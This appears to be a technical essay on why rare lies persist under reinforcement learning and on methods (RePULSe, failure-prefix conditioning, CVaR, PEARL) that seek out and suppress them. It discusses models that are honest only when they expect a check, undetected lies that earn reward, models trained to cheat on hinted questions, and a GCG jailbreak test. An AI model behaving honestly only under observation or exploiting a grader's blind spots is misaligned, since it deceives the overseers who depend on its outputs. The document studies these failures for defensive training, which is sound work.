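In the economics of crime, severe punishment can make up for rare detection. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds that of the alternatives. For an offense that yields Y and carries a punishment worth S, with a probability d of conviction, the expected utility is

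$$EU=d\,U(Y-S)+(1-d)\,U(Y)$$

where U measures how much the person values an income. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average, Y − dS. With Y = g and S = F + g, the offense stops paying at the same threshold as before, d = g/(F + g).

For a risk-neutral offender, halving the conviction rate and doubling the punishment leaves the incentive to offend unchanged and saves money on police and courts. Becker concludes that if all offenders were risk-neutral, society would minimize its losses with a conviction rate close to zero and very severe punishments. He does not think actual offenders are risk-neutral. In his model, the common observation that certainty of conviction deters more than severity of punishment implies that offenders like risk. The best policy then keeps both the conviction rate and the punishment moderate.

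In this theory, a would-be offender knows the odds of being caught and the punishment, and may obey the law without ever having been in court. A policy trained by REINFORCE changes only when the trainer samples an output and applies its reward. This comparison uses two penalty schemes with the same expected penalty of 0.5 per lie, for a policy that lies in 0.01% of its answers. Each run has 1,000 batches of 4,096 outputs, with g = 0.2 and η = 1.

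| Scheme | Lies in the run | Caught lies in the run | Chance that the run has no caught lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 50%, F = 1 | 410 | 205 | almost zero |
| d = 0.05%, F = 1,000 | 410 | 0.2 | 81% |

Under the harsher scheme, four runs in five contain about 410 rewarded lies and no penalty, so the lie becomes about 4% more common. In the other runs, a single caught lie typically makes the lie almost 40% less likely. Averaged over many runs, training makes the lie less common, but a developer who trains one model will probably get a policy that lies slightly more often.

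A language model might still respond to an announced penalty. To do so, it would need to know about the penalty from its prompt or training data, reason about consequences before it answers, and have a goal that the penalty threatens, such as earning reward or avoiding retraining. The announcement could then make many kinds of lie less likely at once, including kinds that the trainer has never sampled. But such a model could also be honest only where it expects a check. In the joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, explicit reasoning about being tested made covert actions less likely. Low lie rates under announced checks are therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves without them.

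### The critic's own training signal

In debate, a second trained system, the critic, does much of the work of detecting lies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the first player gains from an uncaught lie and loses from a caught one, the critic has the opposite incentives and improves by learning to expose lies, which it can practice only in debates that contain them.

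Suppose the critic finds the flaw in a lie with probability d and otherwise misses it, with one logit for each outcome. It earns F + g more by finding the flaw. The derivation for the two-answer policy gives the expected push on the logit for finding it:

$$p\,d(1-d)(F+g)$$

The factor p appears because only a fraction p of debates contain the lie. With g = 0.2, F = 1 and η = 1, a critic that starts at a detection rate of 10% needs about 2.2/p updates to reach the threshold of 1/6, and training reinforces the lie until then. The critic needs about 220 updates if the other player lies in 1% of debates and 22,000 if it lies in 0.01%.

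Making a kind of lie rare can also weaken the critic's ability to catch it. The critic gets little practice detecting the lie, while updates from other debates continue to change the parameters it uses to do so. If its detection rate drifts below the threshold, the lie increases expected reward again and becomes more common until the critic has enough examples to relearn how to detect it.

The equilibrium that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyze excludes such a critic. Their definition requires the player who moves second to reply nearly optimally to every strategy of the first player, including ones the first player doesn't use. Ordinary training puts little pressure on a critic to meet this requirement. Against an opponent that lies in 0.01% of debates, a critic that misses every lie scores an average of only 0.00012 less per debate than one that catches them all.

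Practice on accidental errors can help a critic catch lies that resemble common mistakes. A critic that reviews code will see many accidental bugs, and it can use the same skill of tracing a function through a test case to detect a false claim about that function.

A separately trained lie detector also needs examples of lies. Cundy and Gleave estimate how many answers an expensive grader must label to collect 3,000 of them. If half of the answers are lies, it takes 6,000 labels, and if a tenth are, it takes 30,000. At a lie rate of 0.01%, the same calculation gives 30 million. They found that 300 lies could train a usable detector, which caught 80% of lies with a 5% false-alarm rate. At a lie rate of 0.01%, collecting even 300 would take 3 million labels. The alternative is to train the detector on lies from another source, which risks the high false-alarm rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues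 measured.

### When checking is costly

Some lies may remain for reasons other than slow learning. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that in Becker's analysis, the amount of crime that minimizes society's total loss may be greater than zero because enforcement costs money. The inspection game, a standard model in game theory, leads to a similar result without a planner who chooses it.

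In this game, a policy decides whether to lie and an inspector decides whether to check. A check reduces the inspector's payoff by c and always exposes a lie. An unchecked lie reduces the inspector's payoff by L, which is larger than c. The policy's rewards are the same as before.

The game has no equilibrium in which the policy never lies. If it never lied, the inspector would save money by not checking, and lying would then pay. Nor can the policy always lie, because the inspector would then always check. In equilibrium, both players randomize, and each player's probabilities leave the other with nothing to gain from a change:

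- The inspector checks a fraction g/(F + g) of answers, so lying and honesty earn the same reward.
- The policy lies with probability c/L, so a check costs as much as it saves on average.

If an unchecked lie lowers the inspector's payoff 10,000 times as much as a check does, the policy lies once in 10,000 answers. Longer training can't reduce this rate, since neither player can gain by changing strategy. Larger penalties don't change the lie rate either, which remains c/L. Raising F from 1 to 10 only lets the inspector check 2% of answers instead of 17%.

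In the debate game of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the critic loses no reward for effort, so this argument doesn't apply directly. The argument becomes relevant if a developer deducts reward for long critiques or computing time, or stops checking because recent checks found nothing.

A developer can avoid this outcome by fixing the checking rate in advance and keeping to it even when no lies turn up. With g = 0.2 and F = 1, checking 20% of answers makes honesty the better choice. If the policy responds by never lying, the developer's average loss is 0.2c per answer, compared with c in the inspection game. But 20% is a poor choice for a policy trained on sampled penalties, because the reward gap is only 0.04 and a rare lie would disappear very slowly. Checking half of the answers takes two and a half times as many checks and makes the gap ten times larger.

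## Training that seeks out rare bad outputs

A trainer can sample rare bad outputs, such as lies, more often than the policy would, and then lower their probability under the policy. The trainer has to find the lies, decide how strongly to penalize them, and avoid damaging other answers.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a second model, called the proposal, produces output a with probability q(a). For any quantity f, importance sampling turns an average over the policy's outputs into an average over the proposal's:

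$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[f(a)]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}\,f(a)\right]$$

The ratio π(a)/q(a) is the importance weight. It reduces the influence of outputs that the proposal q produces more often than the policy π does, and increases the influence of those it produces less often. The formula holds whenever the proposal can produce every output the policy can.

In the running example, let p be 0.01% and let the proposal lie half the time. A sampled lie then has a weight of 0.0002, and an honest answer has a weight of almost 2. With Δ = 1, each sampled lie lowers its own logit by 0.0002 instead of about 1. Half the samples are lies, so the expected push is 0.0001, the same as with samples from the policy, but the noise is much lower. The push reaches a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 after 10,000 answers from the policy, or after one answer from the proposal.

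Reweighting therefore avoids batches without lies, but the expected update still contains the factor p. Lowering p from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 4,500 updates at η = 1, although each update needs only a few samples.

Lower noise also makes natural policy gradient more practical. When half of the proposal's samples are lies, one sampled lie moves its own logit by 2ηΔ instead of about 10,000ηΔ, and the odds of lying still fall by the same factor in every update.

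A trainer can also leave out the weights on purpose. Half the samples then lower the lie's logit by nearly 1, so the expected push is about 0.5, which is 5,000 times stronger than with them. This update no longer follows the gradient of average reward, because it gives rare lies far more influence than their frequency would. The trainer has to choose how much.

### RePULSe

A method called RePULSe makes that choice explicit. Zhao and colleagues introduced it in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. It updates the policy in the direction

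$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}[r(s)]-\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla\ln\pi(s)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second lowers the log-probability of outputs drawn from a target distribution σ, and κ sets its strength. The target favors outputs with low rewards:

$$\sigma(s)\propto\pi(s)\,e^{-\beta r(s)}$$

A larger β concentrates the target on the lowest rewards. The factor π(s) keeps it on bad outputs that the policy might still produce.

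In the two-answer example, the share of lies in the target is p/(p + (1 − p)e^(−βΔ)), and the added term pushes the lie's logit down by κ times the difference between that share and p. The table uses β = 10, κ = 0.1 and Δ = 1, and assumes exact samples from the target.

| Lie probability p | Share of lies in the target | Push from the reward term | Push from the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 0.0099 | 0.099 |
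| 0.01% | 69% | 0.0001 | 0.069 |
| One in a million | 2.2% | 0.000001 | 0.0022 |

At p = 0.01%, the added term pushes nearly 700 times as hard as the reward term. Once p is well below e^(−βΔ), here about 0.0045%, the added term's push becomes proportional to p again, though it is about 2,000 times as strong as the reward term's.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a target that contains only outputs below a reward threshold. In the two-answer case, this target consists entirely of lies, so the added push is κ(1 − p) at any p. With κ = 0.1 and η = 1, each tenfold drop would take about 12 updates. But this version did worse in their limited tests. They suspect the exponential version helps the search because it always favors lower rewards, while the threshold gives no signal until a sample falls below it.

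Sampling directly from the target isn't possible, so RePULSe trains a second language model as a proposal. This model may start as a copy of the policy. One training step goes as follows.

1. The proposal writes several answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The trainer computes π(s)e^(−βr(s))/q(s) for each answer and divides by the sum over the group. This self-normalized form of importance sampling is slightly biased, but it works without knowing the constant that would make σ sum to one.
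3. The proposal learns to produce the highly weighted answers more often.
4. The same weighted answers supply the added term in the policy's update, and a separate set of samples from the policy supplies the reward term.

The proposal is trained continually because its target changes as the policy changes. Its training objective strongly penalizes missing any kind of output that is common in the target. A proposal that produced only one kind of lie would not help train the policy against the others.

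If the policy is used as its own proposal, the average added push is still proportional to p. With five samples per prompt and p = 0.01%, only about one prompt in 2,000 yields a lie. That lie gets nearly all the weight in its group, so the added push averages about 5κp. In the other 1,999 groups, the weight goes to whichever honest answers scored lowest. Zhao and colleagues show that, with exact averages, using the policy as the proposal is equivalent to subtracting a multiple of e^(−βr) from the reward. This increases the penalty for a lie but does not add lies to the batch.

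The form of the added term also matters. Zhao and colleagues settled on directly lowering the log-probability of the bad samples. They had first tried REINFORCE on those samples, with the samples' average reward as the baseline, but this raised the probability of bad outputs that scored above the average, and the policy soon learned to produce them. Another candidate, the unlikelihood loss, multiplies each token's push by its probability divided by one minus that probability, so it would again push weakly against rare outputs.

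### The RePULSe experiments

The clearest test of the leveling-off predicted by theory used DistilGPT2, a very small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a". The model wrote at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly of swear words. The outputs were so short that the researchers could compute the total probability of bad outputs exactly, by evaluating the model on each of the about 50,000 possible first tokens.

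Two standard methods, PPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE, reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level. All methods had nearly the same average reward.

The plot shows the logarithm of the probability, so an exponential decline would appear as a straight line and a 1/t decline would flatten. The curve flattens, which fits the tabular theory, and the measurement has no sampling error because the probability was calculated exactly. However, the test used only one prompt and very simple failures. Without a penalty for unnatural text, the trained policy typically wrote things like "member member".

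Zhao and colleagues then trained two larger models on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some designed to elicit harmful answers.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Maximum answer length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Approximate reward range | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
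| An answer counts as bad below | −5 | −7 |
| KL coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Held-out test prompts | 10,000, with 5 answers each | 2,500, with 4 answers each |
| Training runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe draws samples from two models at every step. For a fair comparison, every method used the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many policy updates as the others.

The researchers compared the best tradeoffs each method achieved between average return (reward minus the KL penalty) and bad-output rate. RePULSe achieved better tradeoffs for both models. For the smaller model, the advantage appeared where bad outputs were already less common. It was larger when all methods made the same number of policy updates.

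The bad outputs were rare enough to be relevant here, which also made them hard to count. In a related comparison, the researchers measured the average return of the worst 0.01% of answers for the smaller model and the worst 0.3% for the larger one. They chose these fractions to match the reward thresholds. If bad answers were about that rare, a test of 50,000 answers from the smaller model would contain only about five. Averaging over ten training runs helps, but the measurements remain noisy.

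They also attacked the models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for tokens to append to a prompt so that the model gives a harmful answer. An attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 answers fell below the reward threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test covered only ten prompts.

A method that pushes the probability of bad outputs below the floor left by a KL penalty must lose some average return. In the two-answer example with λ = 0.2 and a reference model that lies 1% of the time, eliminating the lie would lower average return by only about 0.000014 points. Any larger loss would have to come from effects on other answers. In the experiments, setting κ too high reduced average return, and values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best.

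Zhao and colleagues name two main limits besides the small scale. RePULSe did well when ordinary training was close to convergence, so making half as many updates did little harm. With weaker KL penalties, which make training take longer, it fell far behind ordinary methods that made twice as many updates.

Exploration is the more serious limit for very rare lies. A proposal that starts as a copy of a well-trained policy will almost never produce the lie either, so it has few examples to learn from. The exponential target helps if rewards fall gradually on the way to a bad output. They may do so as answers become ruder, but they may not for a false claim about test results.

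Starting RePULSe's proposal from a steered model might help. Activation steering changes a model's internal activations while it generates text. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to construct proposals for estimating the probability of harmful outputs, some of which appear only after 10,000 or more samples. RePULSe's proposal would still have to find the kinds of lie that the policy actually tells. A proposal that works well is also a model trained to misbehave, and Zhao and colleagues warn that someone could leak or steal it.

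### Starting from the beginning of a failure

A trainer can reuse past failures instead of training another model. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, for mathematics problems that a model almost always solved. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset.

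1. The model attempted each problem 128 times. It solved 2,455 problems every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times.
2. From each of those 2,147 problems, the researchers took one wrong solution and cut it off at nine points, after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length.
3. The model continued each beginning 32 times. The researchers kept the beginning from which it reached the right answer closest to half the time.
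4. They added that beginning to the prompt and trained the model with Dr. GRPO, using 16 continuations per prompt.

| Training data | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems | 40.7% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems with failure prefixes | 44.5% |

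Ordinary training on the nearly solved problems barely improved the model, while training on the same problems with failure prefixes helped about as much as training on new, harder ones. The exact cutting point made little difference. Cutting every wrong solution in half gave 44.3% and avoided the search for the best prefix. Collecting new failures from the trained model and repeating the procedure raised the average to 45.0%.

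In the gradient formula for many situations, the method increases d(s), the share of training spent in situation s. The policy rarely reaches the start of a wrong solution on its own, but the bad output is common once it is there. By adding that start to the prompt, the trainer can present the situation as often as necessary.

The same approach could help with lies that develop in stages. In the earlier example, one report in a hundred leaves out the crash, and one in a hundred of those then includes the false claim that the tests passed. If a trainer starts generation after the omission, the chance of the false claim rises from 0.01% to 1%, and the push against the false token becomes about 100 times stronger. But this training does not directly make the omission less likely, because the omission is now part of the prompt.

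Starting from a prefix helps less when the lie takes only one sentence. A prefix that ends before that sentence may leave the lie as rare as it was, and one that includes it comes too late to prevent the lie. The trainer could reward a retraction, but this would teach the model to correct false claims rather than avoid making them. In mathematics, by contrast, a recovery is a full success because only the final answer counts.

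The results also don't show how much rarer the original failures became, because Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on other problems. When they sampled the training problems again before the second round, 2,124 had between one and seven failures in 128 attempts, compared with 2,147 at the start, though these were not necessarily the same problems.

One drawback of training on failure prefixes is that it apparently made the model less likely to follow any partial solution, even a correct one. On one set of test problems, giving the starting model the first 30% of a wrong solution lowered its accuracy from 50.3% to 38.3%, while the trained model's accuracy fell only from 53.4% to 46.9%. But the first 30% of a correct solution raised the starting model's accuracy by 20 points and the trained model's by only 12.

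Finding the failures also takes a lot of compute. The 128 attempts per problem used 3.32 billion tokens, and choosing the prefixes used another 1.94 billion. Stopping at the first failure and testing fewer prefixes would reduce these to 0.64 billion and 0.11 billion. But a lie with a probability of 0.01% per attempt would appear in 128 attempts on only about one prompt in 80.

### Optimizing the worst outcomes

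Another option is to train on a measure of the worst outcomes instead of the average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst fraction u of outputs. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an equivalent form that is easier to optimize:

$$\text{CVaR}_u=\max_b\left\{b-\frac{1}{u}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b-r,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

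At the maximum, b is the reward that separates the worst fraction u from the rest.

Suppose honest answers earn 1, lies earn 0 and u is 1%. If p is below 1%, the worst 1% of outputs contains all the lies plus some honest answers, and CVaR equals 1 − p/u. Its gradient is 100 times the ordinary one, but still proportional to p. If p is above 1%, the worst 1% consists entirely of lies, so CVaR is 0 and its gradient is zero, even though the policy lies more often.

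Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, avoid starting on such a plateau. They first fine-tune the model on good examples, then train on whole batches before gradually narrowing to the worst outputs in each. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-J 6B to continue movie reviews positively and to continue toxic text without toxicity. They report better results than ordinary training across all prompts, with the largest gains on the most negative ones. In these tasks, much of the tail comes from difficult prompts rather than rare answers to ordinary prompts.

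CVaR also wastes samples. From a batch of 4,096 answers, a trainer with u = 1% keeps about 41. At p = 0.01%, two batches in three contain no lie. The 41 answers are then the worst honest ones, and training pushes against clumsy wording or unpopular but true statements. Liu, Wu and colleagues warn that a very small u can make a model needlessly cautious, less helpful and less varied. Their model accepts u as an input so users can choose it for each application. Its training answers still come from the policy, so training does not find lies that the policy hardly ever produces.

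### Training on collected failures

If a trainer already has examples of the bad behavior, the simplest method is to lower their probability directly. Researchers call this gradient ascent because it increases the usual training loss. For a single output, the push on its logit has size one minus the output's probability, so it stays close to 1 even when the output is very rare. The push also never stops, because a log-probability can fall without limit. In a network, this continued training changes parameters that also affect other outputs.

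*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang et al., 2026) measured the damage in models trained to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The researchers then tried to remove the cheating. They counted how often the hint made a model switch to the wrong option on questions it otherwise answered correctly. They applied gradient ascent to the cheating examples, along with normal training on questions without hints.

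For Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, gradient ascent reduced the cheating rate from 71.9% to 0.6%, largely because the model stopped giving usable answers. It answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, compared with 45.6% after supervised fine-tuning on honest solutions. For the larger GPT-OSS-20B, the cheating rate was still 44.7% after gradient ascent, compared with 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning.

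RePULSe uses the same kind of push. To limit the damage, it combines the push with ordinary reinforcement learning, gives it a small coefficient, and draws new bad outputs as the policy changes. A fixed collection of bad outputs can become outdated, because the policy may stop telling the collected lies but continue to tell others.

### Whether the behavior returns

Developers often continue training a model after removing a bad behavior. Because different behaviors share the network's parameters, this training may raise the log-odds of the lie. An increase of 4.6 would turn a lie rate of 0.01% into about 1%, and a rate of one in a million into about 0.01%. A lower starting rate therefore leaves a margin of safety, even if it makes no visible difference to average reward.

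He and colleagues tested whether the corrections lasted by training the corrected models again, either on unrelated reasoning examples or on examples of the original misbehavior. They also proposed PEARL, a method that resembles failure-prefix conditioning. It stores responses from the misbehaving model and runs GRPO both from ordinary prompts and from the beginnings of those responses. This trains the model to recover from misbehavior that has already begun. The table shows the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

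| Method of removal | Right after removal | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The cheating rate roughly doubled after training on unrelated data, whichever method had been used to remove the cheating. For comparison, the original model followed wrong hints 26.1% of the time before it was trained to cheat. PEARL's advantage did not hold in every case, as supervised fine-tuning held up better against 2,000 cheating examples for Qwen3-4B.

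A second experiment suggests that the rate of a behavior just after its removal only partly predicts how well the removal will last. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time. GRPO with eight samples per prompt reduced the rate to 0.25%, and one version of PEARL reduced it to 0.13%. These rates correspond to two harmful answers and one, out of 800 test answers. After further training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rate was 3.2% for the GRPO model and 0.12% for the PEARL model.

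Part of the gap arose because PEARL used more samples. GRPO with the same 24 samples per prompt ended at 1.5%, still well above PEARL. He et al. attribute the rest to coverage. Once GRPO has mostly removed the behavior, its samples rarely include a response that has started to go wrong, so the model gets little practice recovering. These behaviors were common before removal, and no comparable test exists for a lie that was rare from the start.

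### The need to recognize a lie

All these methods need a grader that can recognize a bad output once the trainer has sampled it. RePULSe and CVaR use a reward model, failure-prefix conditioning checks the final answer, and PEARL uses either an answer check or a language model as a judge. When He and colleagues tested PEARL with three other judges, the rate of harmful answers never exceeded 1.4%, so it is unlikely that the model had just learned to satisfy one judge. They caution that a judge may be less reliable for subtle behavior.

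A search for bad outputs would also miss any lie that the grader never detects. Suppose such a lie earns a reward of 1.2 and an honest answer earns 1. With β = 10, RePULSe's target contains the lie only about a seventh as often as the policy produces it, so the added term makes the lie slightly more likely, as the reward term already does. In CVaR training, the lie ranks above honest answers, so it is never among the worst outcomes. A trainer can't use it as a failure prefix either, because no one has marked it as a failure.

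False alarms become a larger problem when a method searches for low scores. In the earlier false-alarm example, lies make up only 0.9% of flagged answers when p = 0.01%. A proposal that reproduced the flagged answers would supply mostly honest ones, which training would then make less likely. Zhao and colleagues set strict thresholds for counting bad outputs partly because their reward models also gave low scores to nonsense. On ordinary prompts, their proposals tended to produce nonsense rather than harmful text.

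A slower, more accurate grader could separate the lies from the false alarms. Searching makes such a grader more practical, since a proposal that lies half the time produces one lie for every two answers checked, compared with one in 10,000 from the policy. But the trainer first needs enough correctly labeled lies to train the proposal to produce them.
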